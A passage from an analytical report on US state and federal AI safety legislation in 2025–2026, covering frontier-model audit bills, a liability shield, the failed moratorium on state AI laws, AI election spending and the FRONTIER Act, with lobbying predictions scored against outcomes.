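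Two of the companies that would have to pay for audits supported them, while associations representing much of the technology industry opposed them. The split was not between the largest developers and the smallest. TechNet again took the opposite side from its member Anthropic.

### The liability shield

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about another Illinois bill. SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham filed in February 2026, would have protected a frontier developer from liability for catastrophes that it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the developer had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, agree to be bound by the EU's safety requirements, or reach a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

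Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a careless but not reckless mistake by a developer causes $5 billion of damage, and that a court would make the developer pay in full. Without the shield, the expected cost would be $5 million a year, more than the $2 million audit. In return for the shield, the developer would publish the kind of documents that most large developers already published. OpenAI had also signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it might have qualified without doing anything new.

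OpenAI had backed the bill by April 10 (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). The same month, Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", according to Fortune. That was an overstatement, since the bill left developers liable for intentional and reckless harm. Anthropic instead favoured SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection.

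Senators extended the committee deadline for SB 3444 three times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, the day after the Senate passed SB 315. OpenAI had wanted the shield in SB 3444 and accepted the audit in SB 315, but only the audit became law. If OpenAI was hoping to trade one for the other, it failed to get both into a single bill, whereas the Bells and the long-distance carriers had put both sides of their trade into one bill in 1996.

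### What changed in half a year

Anthropic's Mythos model may have helped make the Illinois House vote unanimous, but there is little to connect it with the audit provision in particular. Anthropic restricted the model's release in April 2026 because it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. CSIS reports that this alarmed the White House enough for officials to consider reviewing powerful models before release, though the White House settled for a voluntary scheme. The Illinois votes came a month after the restricted release, but legislators there had filed several frontier AI bills in February. Michigan's bill, which would also require audits, predates Mythos too, since Carnegie Endowment (2025) was already comparing it with RAISE and SB 53 in July 2025. Capitol News Illinois reports that the Illinois sponsors argued from experience with social media and the availability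 of auditors.

The wording of the audit requirements doesn't explain much either. NYU Stern calls New York's original requirement similar to Illinois's. The audits in the July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would also have checked compliance, starting in 2030, two years later than Illinois's. Legislators removed them anyway, so a mild audit with a long delay didn't win over the opponents.

The clearest change was in the companies' positions. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 after the audits were removed, but it supported SB 315 with the audits included. OpenAI also supported SB 315, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes the company calling it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws". The companies' support probably made it much harder for trade associations to argue that developers couldn't accept audits.

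The audit duty had also become easier to accept. By 2026 the developers already had to publish frameworks in California, and New York's act was due to take effect in January 2027, so the main new requirement in Illinois was an outside check. Many developers had also promised outside evaluation under the EU's code. An audit bill in 2025 would have imposed the frameworks, the reporting and the audit all at once. This suggests that a provision's chances in one state depend partly on what other states have already enacted, which a forecaster who considers each bill in isolation will miss.

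The main alternative explanation is the difference between the governors. Hochul negotiated a weaker RAISE Act, while Pritzker said on the evening of the House vote that he looked forward to signing SB 315. Pritzker may have been willing to sign an audit bill without any company's support, or the two companies may have supported the bill because they could see it was going to pass. Both the companies and the governor were friendlier in Illinois, so these cases can't separate the two explanations.

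### Massachusetts

Massachusetts seemed to offer a better test, because OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on the same provision. An earlier bill, S. 2630, left outside audits optional. On July 23, 2026, an amendment from Senator Rush added the yearly audit and the evaluations to AI rules inside a large economic development bill, and the Senate passed the package just after midnight. Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) reports that senators had attached a disputed change to a tax rebate law. Two weeks earlier, the House had voted 148 to 2 for its own version, which had no rules for frontier AI, and Governor Maura Healey hadn't proposed any.

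Anthropic called the Senate text the strongest AI legislation in the country, Ryan reports. Donnie Fowler of OpenAI compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. He argued that the evaluations would slow the release of models that help defend against cyberattacks. The amendment doesn't make releases wait for an evaluation, although the evaluations would take up staff time. OpenAI wrote to the negotiators and the sponsor, Senator Barry Finegold, on August 18 and 19, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). It asked them to copy the Illinois approach instead. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* lists Google as another opponent, and the safety groups Encode and Secure AI Project as supporters.

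| | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois | SB 3444, Illinois (liability shield) | Massachusetts evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No formal position in June 2025; welcomed the signed act | Supported | Opposed | Supports |
| OpenAI | Welcomed the signed act | Supported | Supported | Opposes |
| Google | None reported | None reported | None reported | Opposes |
| Trade associations | Opposed | Opposed | None reported | None reported |

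On July 30 the two chambers appointed three senators, including Finegold, and three representatives to agree on a common text. They hadn't done so by December 3 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The bill expires if it doesn't reach Healey by January 5, 2027. In mid-November Michael Moran, the House majority leader, said he didn't expect the legislature to finish all 13 bills then in negotiation (Lisinski, 2026, *Lower your expectations*). On December 3, 12 were still unfinished. At that pace only about two more would be done by the deadline, though legislatures tend to speed up at the end.

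Because the AI rules are part of a bigger bill, they could fail for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a dispute over tax rebates. Suppose the bill has a 60% chance of passing in time. If it passes, there is a 25% chance that the evaluations stay in, a 35% chance that negotiators fall back on an Illinois-style audit, and a 40% chance that they drop both. The evaluations then have a 15% chance of becoming law. There is a 24% chance that the bill passes without any outside checks because of lobbying or the House's indifference, and a 40% chance that the whole bill expires. On these invented figures, if Massachusetts has no audit law on January 6, the most likely reason is that the bill ran out of time.

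### Conviction or advantage

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to capture its regulators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had supported a law exempting smaller firms. The exemption weakens the simplest form of the accusation, because an audit requirement can't drive an exempt startup out of the market.

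The duty could still hurt other large developers more than Anthropic. Since February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy has called for risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. The Massachusetts text requires new risk reports every 180 days and outside review of each. Complying would cost Anthropic something, but probably less than it would cost a competitor that has no such routine. Anthropic would also be expected to favor such a duty if it thought its practices were right and wanted everyone to follow them.

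The same doubt applies to OpenAI. Its support for the Illinois audit may be sincere, or it may be a way to establish a mild rule as the national standard before a stricter one spreads. Its letters to Massachusetts used the Illinois law this way, though its complaint about conflicting state rules may still be valid.

Some evidence would help show whether a company supports a rule out of conviction or mainly to burden rivals. A company that acts from conviction should sometimes support rules that cost it more than they cost its competitors. It should also follow the practice where no law requires it, and keep its position when its own interest changes, for instance after it falls behind on the practice. A company that mainly wants to burden rivals should lose interest when an amendment gives them a cheap way to comply. Internal documents that compare a rule's cost to the company with its cost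 to competitors would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them.

Anthropic opposed a liability shield that would have protected it too, but this is only modest evidence that it acted from conviction, because OpenAI has many more consumer users and may have had more to gain from the shield. If a company acting from conviction would oppose the shield 80% of the time, and one seeking an advantage 50% of the time, someone who began with even odds on the two motives would move only to about 62% for conviction. Public appearances are even weaker evidence. Finegold spoke in October at an Axios event with Anthropic's logo on the backdrop (photograph in Moberg 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*), but he had already sponsored the AI rules by then.

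A company's motive for endorsing a bill hardly matters when forecasting a single vote. Legislators hear the same endorsement whatever the motive, and if they discount it, it is because of what they believe about the company, rightly or wrongly. A forecaster would do better to ask legislators what they believe, or look at how they responded when opponents raised the accusation.

Motive matters more for predicting what a company will do next, but even then the company's record is usually a better guide. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, asked that existing commitments count under SB 53, endorsed SB 315 and opposed the Massachusetts evaluations. A forecaster who assumed that OpenAI accepts rules close to its existing commitments and resists those that go well beyond them would have predicted all four positions without judging its sincerity. Anthropic's record is harder to use, since it has objected to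 parts of several bills and then supported most of the final versions. Its motive would matter most if a state proposed a duty that Anthropic doesn't meet but its competitors do.

### Scoring the predictions

The table lists the trade associations as the stronger lobby in New York, where no large developer defended the audit. In Illinois, two of the leading developers opposed several associations, and neither side was clearly stronger.

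| Provision | Stronger-lobby | Cancelling-lobbies | Deadlock | Existing-practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit, RAISE Act, 2025 | Right | Inapplicable | Right | Right |
| Audit, SB 315, 2026 | Inapplicable | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Liability shield, SB 3444, 2026 | Inapplicable | Inapplicable | Right | Inapplicable |

The existing-practice prediction fails in Illinois because the state's audit is the first binding outside check that companies weren't known to undergo already. A looser definition of existing practice would count the outside testing that developers had promised Europe, but it would also reverse the prediction's score for New York. The prediction that low-cost duties survive does better in Illinois but worse in New York, where a similar audit would have come with more unfamiliar duties.

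The cancelling-lobbies score for SB 315 relies on the near-unanimous votes, which are a poor measure of what officials wanted before the lobbying started. For the liability shield, the only evidence that legislators disliked it is that it failed, and inferring their wishes from the outcome would make the prediction correct automatically. The deadlock prediction was correct for the shield, but this is weak evidence because most bills die in committee, with or without an opponent like Anthropic.

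The predictions can't be scored for Massachusetts yet. The deadlock and existing-practice predictions both imply that the evaluations won't survive in full, as does the stronger-lobby prediction if OpenAI and Google together count as stronger than Anthropic. If the negotiators drop the evaluations, that will do little to distinguish between these three predictions. If the evaluations become law, all three will have been wrong, and the outcome will favour the cancelling-lobbies prediction, provided the House negotiators wanted the rules. An Illinois-style audit in the final text would be harder to interpret, because OpenAI asked for it and Anthropic has already supported one.

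## The attempts to bar state AI laws, 2025 to early 2026

While California and New York were writing their safety laws in 2025, most of the AI industry was asking Congress to stop states from regulating AI at all. Companies that fought each other over audits and liability largely agreed on this, so the stronger-lobby prediction should have been most likely to hold here. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban. Five months later, President Trump issued an executive order that gave the industry part of what it wanted.

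### A ban with nothing to replace state law

Obsolete traces the idea of barring state AI laws to May 2024, when Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute proposed a "learning period moratorium" on AI laws. That December, a bipartisan House task force suggested overriding state laws alongside a strong federal standard. Its Republican co-chair, Jay Obernolte, said in February 2025 that "we can't preempt something with nothing". But in May, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the year's main budget bill, with no federal rules to replace state laws, and the House passed the bill by one vote. Public Citizen, a consumer group, estimated that the ban would override more than 200 state laws.

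The ban was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Obsolete reported that Amazon and Google shared a lobbyist with them on the issue, and that American Edge, a group backed by Meta, planned to spend seven figures on ads. A lobbyist told Obsolete that the proposal came from the investors at a16z. The larger companies also wanted it but feared that asking for it openly would look greedy, so a forecaster who relied on their public statements would have underestimated their support.

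Anthropic was the main exception. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times, because it would block state action without creating a national policy to replace it. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) mentions that some other technology companies also opposed it. But no organised segment of the industry opposed it, so I count the industry as largely united.

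### The broadband condition

A budget bill of this kind needs only a simple majority in the Senate, not the usual 60 votes, but the Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions that have too little to do with the budget. In June Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made compliance with the ban a condition for states to receive a share of $500 million in new federal broadband funds. The Senate parliamentarian, who rules on such questions, approved this, which surprised even senators. She then reopened her decision, and Republicans made it clearer that only states that took the new money would put their share of the existing $42.5 billion broadband programme at risk.

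If Congress had divided the new money in the same proportions as the old, every dollar a state accepted would have put $85 at risk. Rural states were the most exposed. Obsolete compares Montana and New York, which were due to receive similar amounts from the existing programme, worth 22% of Montana's state budget and 0.3% of New York's. The condition therefore put the most pressure on Republican states, which had shown the least interest in regulating AI. Axios (2025) judged that it backfired, because opponents could now warn that states would lose their broadband money.

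### The votes that decided it

Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so four Republican votes were enough to defeat the ban if all 47 senators on the Democratic side voted to remove it. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul signed a letter asking the majority leader to remove the ban, and Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott had expressed concerns. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* counts Ron Johnson as another rebel.

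If each of these six had a 60% chance of voting to remove the ban, independently of the others, the ban would have had a 46% chance of surviving. That chance would have risen to 66% if Blackburn were certain to vote with Cruz, and dropped to 32% if she were certain to vote against him. The real votes weren't independent, since a senator who leaves a deal makes it easier for others to follow, so her decision probably mattered even more.

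Cruz reached a deal with Blackburn on the last weekend in June. It shortened the ban to five years and exempted state laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, provided they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, and opponents argued that it would fail this test because it affects AI so directly. The conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office. She withdrew from the deal by Monday night, saying in a statement to MeriTalk that the provision could let Big Tech keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives".

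Artists, child-safety groups and conservative activists therefore have the clearest link to a vote, because they all had influence with Blackburn. State officials probably influenced more senators, though it is harder to show which ones. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the committee's senior Democrat, includes 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that 260 state legislators, half of them Republicans, also wrote to Congress. Consumer groups worked hard to keep the Democrats united, but defeating the ban also required Republican votes.

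Nothing in the record connects Anthropic's opposition to a particular vote. Blackburn's stated reasons had little to do with catastrophic risk, and Transformer reports that the company's lobbying mainly annoyed the White House.

The final margin greatly exaggerates senators' opposition to the ban. Once Blackburn had left the deal, the ban was likely to fail, and its supporters gained nothing by voting for it. Cruz himself voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis voted to keep it. Perhaps three or four senators decided the outcome.

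The ban would have faced trouble in the House too. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican, had said she would vote against the budget bill if it came back with the ban. Inside Privacy reports that the House passed the final version by 218 to 214, so two members changing sides would have defeated it. Trump wanted the tax cuts in the bill far more than the ban. According to Axios (2025), he never said anything specific about the ban, although his advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios had supported it. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, told AP that he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral.

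### The defence bill and the December order

In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered putting a similar rule into the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Members are reluctant to vote against that bill over one provision. This time Trump publicly asked for a single federal standard, either in that bill or in a separate one. But the defence bill needs Democratic votes in the Senate, and many of the Republicans who had opposed the summer's ban objected again. In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defence bill wasn't the right place for it.

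The White House had meanwhile prepared an executive order to challenge state AI laws. A draft leaked in November, and the White House then paused it, according to *Silicon Valley Found a Cure for Accountability. It Takes Six Months*, a newsletter essay by Tomorrow's Mess. Trump signed the order on December 11. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and it told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and withhold some leftover broadband money from states that had them. It also asked Trump's advisers to recommend a federal law.

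An executive order can't repeal a state law. The task force has to persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law, and companies have to obey the state law until it does. Governor Hochul still signed New York's RAISE Act later the same month, and Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026. The order may have had more effect where the White House could pressure members of its own party. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI bill, but he resisted. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that he won his June primary.

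The White House published its recommendations in March 2026. CSIS describes them as a lean document with seven parts, one of which asks Congress to override burdensome state AI laws, including future ones. The order had told the advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, an issue that had cost Cruz votes the previous summer. The recommendations are not binding, and Congress returned to the question of overriding state laws in June as part of its frontier safety bills.

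### Why the industry lost in Congress and won an order

Cruz needed 50 of the 53 Republican senators to keep the ban in the budget bill, while the executive order needed only Trump. Trump had stayed out of the argument in June but joined it by November, and that change predicted the order better than the companies' spending did.

The industry's opponents were also better organised than its advantage in money would suggest. By Olson's reasoning, state officials organise easily because there are few of them and each has a lot to lose when Congress takes away a power. They also already know their state's senators. Cruz had little to offer them. The Bells and the long-distance carriers had each gained a market in 1996, but the fifty states would have shared only $500 million in return for ten years without the power to regulate AI.

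A simpler explanation is that Republican leaders wouldn't risk a huge tax bill for one provision on AI. This fits the events of the summer well, since the White House said then that Trump fully supported the bill without the ban. It is a weaker explanation for the autumn, when an attempt to put the ban in another bill also failed after Trump had asked for it, though by then Democrats could block it.

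It is also unclear whether the order resulted from lobbying. Sacks was a venture capitalist before he joined the government and probably didn't need persuading that state AI laws were a mistake. An administration with no interest in the companies' money might have issued a similar order.

### Election money

Leading the Future, the largest AI campaign network, started in August 2025, so its spending can't explain the Senate vote a month earlier, though the defeat may have encouraged its backers. It wants light regulation and a national standard that overrides state law. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) lists gifts of $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of a16z, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. The network has a separate arm for each party's candidates.

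Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and also supports candidates of both parties. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit tied to the network, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's donations on elections, but a group that receives money for one purpose can shift its other funds to another.

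Announced totals are a poor guide to actual spending. Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In early November, Gage counted only $27.9 million in spending by the industry side. Sataua puts spending by all AI groups at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

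The most expensive contest was the June primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, sought the Democratic nomination. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Fortune (2026) reported that it was then the only race in which the two sides had directly opposed each other. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of regulation.

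After that, the networks became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The table shows the New York primary and five competitive November races, with figures from Sataua and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side | Result |
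|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores | $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Graham, a Republican, partly from a data centre group | None reported | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th district | $260,000 for Moskowitz, a Democrat | $857,000 for Singer, a Republican | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st district | $590,000 for Flint, a Republican | None reported | Flint conceded |
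| Colorado 8th district | None reported | $600,000 against Evans, a Republican | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | None reported | $274,000 for Ricketts, a Republican | Ricketts won |

The side with more AI money won two of the six races. A forecaster who bet against the Republican in each of the five November races would have been right in four, and Democrats won control of both chambers, as Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. Public anger about data centres hurt some candidates with industry support. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

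Six races can't show that the money had no effect. Campaign groups spend most where the result is in doubt, so a candidate who loses with their help might have lost by more without it.

A high overall success rate is also weak evidence that money works, because a network can raise its rate by giving small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose methods the AI groups copied, claimed a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

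Election results also don't measure influence that works through fear. White thinks much of Fairshake's power in Congress came from members' worry that it might spend against them. In the protection-for-sale model, too, a lobby's offers can affect the bargaining even if it never has to pay. If AI money works this way, the November losses should weaken its influence. Stan reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Before treating a network as powerful, a forecaster should therefore look at its record in close races and at whether legislators facing re-election have changed their positions.

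### Scoring the predictions

The table lists the technology companies as the stronger lobby, because they had far more money and the support of the White House's advisers.

| Decision | Stronger-lobby | Cancelling-lobbies | Deadlock | Existing-practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in the budget bill, July 2025 | Wrong | Inapplicable | Right | Inapplicable |
| Similar rule in the defence bill, December 2025 | Wrong | Inapplicable | Right | Inapplicable |
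| Executive order, December 2025 | Right | Inapplicable | Wrong | Inapplicable |

The first two scores for the stronger lobby would change if state officials were treated as a lobby, because the officials were well organised and had a great deal at stake. The governors' and attorneys general's letters were public before the July vote, so a forecaster could have counted them.

The order counts against the deadlock prediction for the same reason as the steel tariffs, because the president acted alone despite organised opposition. If the question were only whether state laws stayed in force, the prediction would have been correct all three times. Its two successes in Congress are also weaker evidence than they seem, because provisions that leaders attach to unrelated bills are often dropped before the final vote, whoever opposes them.

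## The frontier AI safety bills in Congress, June to December 2026

In 2025 the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws that offered the states almost nothing in return. In 2026 several members of Congress proposed a trade instead, in which AI developers would accept federal safety duties and Congress would override some state laws. By early December neither chamber had passed such a bill. The proposals are still useful to a forecaster because their sponsors kept changing the terms and safety groups changed their positions in response.

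### The June proposals

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on June 2, 2026. Two days later, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and that Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. Charlie Bullock works at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group concerned with catastrophic risks.

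The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, listed the blueprint's main requirements as evaluations for severe risks, transparency reports that outsiders can compare, third-party audits and a "procurement gate", which would presumably make federal contracts depend on meeting the other three. The institute objected that all four rely on methods nobody has developed yet, so OpenAI endorsed audits before anyone knew how demanding they would be.

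The Great American AI Act took most of its duties from the laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Its main addition was a requirement that, every six months, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. Unlike Illinois auditors, these evaluators would also judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate.

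Bullock considers the licence essential. When developers choose and pay their auditors, as in Illinois, auditors have a reason to compete by causing as little trouble as possible. A regulator that can revoke licences limits this. But he found the draft unclear about what would happen to a developer that ignored its evaluator's criticism.

In return, the draft would have stopped states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

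### Why safety groups refused the price

It was unclear exactly which laws the clause covered. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the three state safety laws and override a California law on disclosing training data. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override the state safety laws.

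Bullock expected courts to judge a state law by its effect, whatever its wording. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, the clause would cover a state rule on chatbots if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models. Bullock thought the clause would almost certainly override Texas rules against building models to produce child sexual abuse material, and might override many state laws on children's use of chatbots. He worried most that it would block laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029.

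Suppose a safety group values the federal duties at 10 points, the three existing state laws at 4, and the future state laws that a broad clause would block at 9. Under the broad clause, the group would give up 13 points to gain 10, so it would refuse. Under a narrow clause that replaced only the existing laws, it would give up 4 points to gain 10, so it would accept.

Now suppose a developer loses 3 points from the federal duties, gains 1 from replacing three state laws with one federal law, and gains 6 from freedom from future state laws. Overall, it gains 4 points from the broad clause and loses 2 from the narrow one. Each side then prefers the version the other rejects. The narrow version can still succeed if developers already meet most of the federal duties, or if they get something else from the bill.

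The reactions in June fit this account, since most objections concerned preemption rather than the duties. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake". His group had already run ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk but opposed preemption. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

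Bullock judged that the draft had the best federal safety rules anyone had proposed but would do more harm than good. He predicted that most of the AI safety community would support the bill or stay neutral if its authors could show that the clause replaced only state laws on subjects the bill itself regulated.

### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with four more sponsors from both parties. They narrowed the preemption clause to state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and exempted laws that protect minors.

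| Provision | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | State laws on model development, for three years | State laws on transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Narrower but permanent |
| Licensed evaluation | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Fewer companies |
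| Yearly compliance audit | Part of the licensed evaluation | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Separate duty |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Stricter |
| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency order from the Commerce Department | Added |
| Whistleblower protection | For reporting violations of federal AI law | None | Dropped |

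The FRONTIER Act extends some duties to companies that the June draft exempted, so the changes weren't simply concessions to win support. A company with $10 million in revenue and a model above the computing threshold would have owed nothing under the June draft, but under the FRONTIER Act it would have to publish reports on its models and disclose incidents. A company with $600 million in annual revenue would probably need only the compliance audit, which doesn't require a licensed auditor. Perhaps five companies would need the licensed evaluation.

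The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) partly fills the gap that Bullock found. After each evaluation, a developer has 14 days to tell the evaluator how it will fix any problems, and the evaluator then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. Commerce can revoke an evaluator's licence if models the evaluator approved turn out to be inadequately protected. Evaluators are immune from most lawsuits, which should encourage firms to enter the business but removes one reason to be careful. Developers still choose and pay their evaluators.

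The evaluators' standard may be easier to meet than it sounds. Safeguards count as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and has a one in ten chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on a literal reading the model passes. An evaluator might weigh deaths more heavily than this calculation does, and the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules.

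A developer that broke the main duties would owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A developer that published its safety framework 90 days late could owe $90 million. State attorneys general could sue for the penalty if the US attorney general didn't.

Bullock's prediction was fairly accurate. Lori Trahan's office collected reactions from the following week in *What They're Saying*, where he called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, called it a step in the right direction. But Trahan's office chose the quotations, and none are from Americans for Responsible Innovation or any frontier developer.

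The revised bill also added an emergency power and shortened the reporting deadline, so the narrower preemption wasn't the only reason for the warmer reception. One supporter cited a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident may have made the bill's requirements seem more urgent, much as a surge of imports can lead to a quota without a change in lobbying.

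AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, still wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal rules were ready. If the FRONTIER Act became law on January 1, 2027 and overrode state laws at once, developers wouldn't have to publish a federal safety framework until January 2028. The licensed evaluations would start later, a year after Commerce licensed the first evaluator able to take on a client. In the meantime, developers' duties under California law would no longer apply.

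### The Senate talks

In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone within the decade. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported the view that only one bill had a chance of passing before 2027. The Democrat Amy Klobuchar wrote it with Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, urged Congress to act before it adjourned, with a "bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection".

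The senators didn't publish a text, but Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays the terms that Reuters learned from aides and others close to the talks. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of some models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

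The senators disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, also raised concerns, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). She had helped stop the 2022 privacy bill. Others in Congress wanted to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to pause AI development, and Representative Ro Khanna wanted a new federal agency and criminal penalties for companies.

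Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by September 29. Cruz said that the parties hadn't agreed and that any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. Lobbyists took part in the talks, so companies may have influenced the disagreement. But no company is known to have opposed the bill openly, and OpenAI was asking for quick action.

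### Anthropic's draft

On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) describes its terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The bill would override state laws on much the same three subjects as the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators would register with Commerce but wouldn't need a licence, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe.

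The two bills differ most on who has to go to court. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and the developer can then ask a court to lift it. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays in use until a judge agrees with the government.

Suppose that, if Commerce is right about the danger, each day of use carries a 1% chance of a $1 billion accident. Waiting for a court to decide would cost $10 million a day on average. If Commerce is wrong, each day of suspension costs the developer $30 million. Suspending the model before the court rules is then better only if Commerce is right more than 75% of the time. If the accident would cost $20 billion, the threshold falls to 13%. People who expect very large accidents will therefore prefer the FRONTIER Act's rule even if they don't trust the Commerce Department much.

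Anthropic had some reason to distrust it. On June 12 the administration used export controls to force the company to withdraw its Fable 5 model, with no procedure for contesting the decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says that the administration regularly blocks releases using unpublished criteria. Both bills would make Commerce the only agency able to suspend a model, so developers could gain from a federal law even if it preempted little. This weakens the earlier conclusion that developers would reject a narrow preemption clause.

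Safety groups reacted badly to Anthropic's draft. Bullock repeated his objection to unlicensed evaluators, and Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic replied that its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The leaked draft is better evidence than Anthropic's public statements of what the company would accept, because Anthropic wrote it for legislators and didn't expect outsiders to read it. The draft is milder than Anthropic's position in Massachusetts, where it was supporting stricter evaluations than its competitors wanted. The company may have wanted less than it was supporting there, or it may have been offering a mild version that it thought Republicans could accept.

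### An outline without preemption

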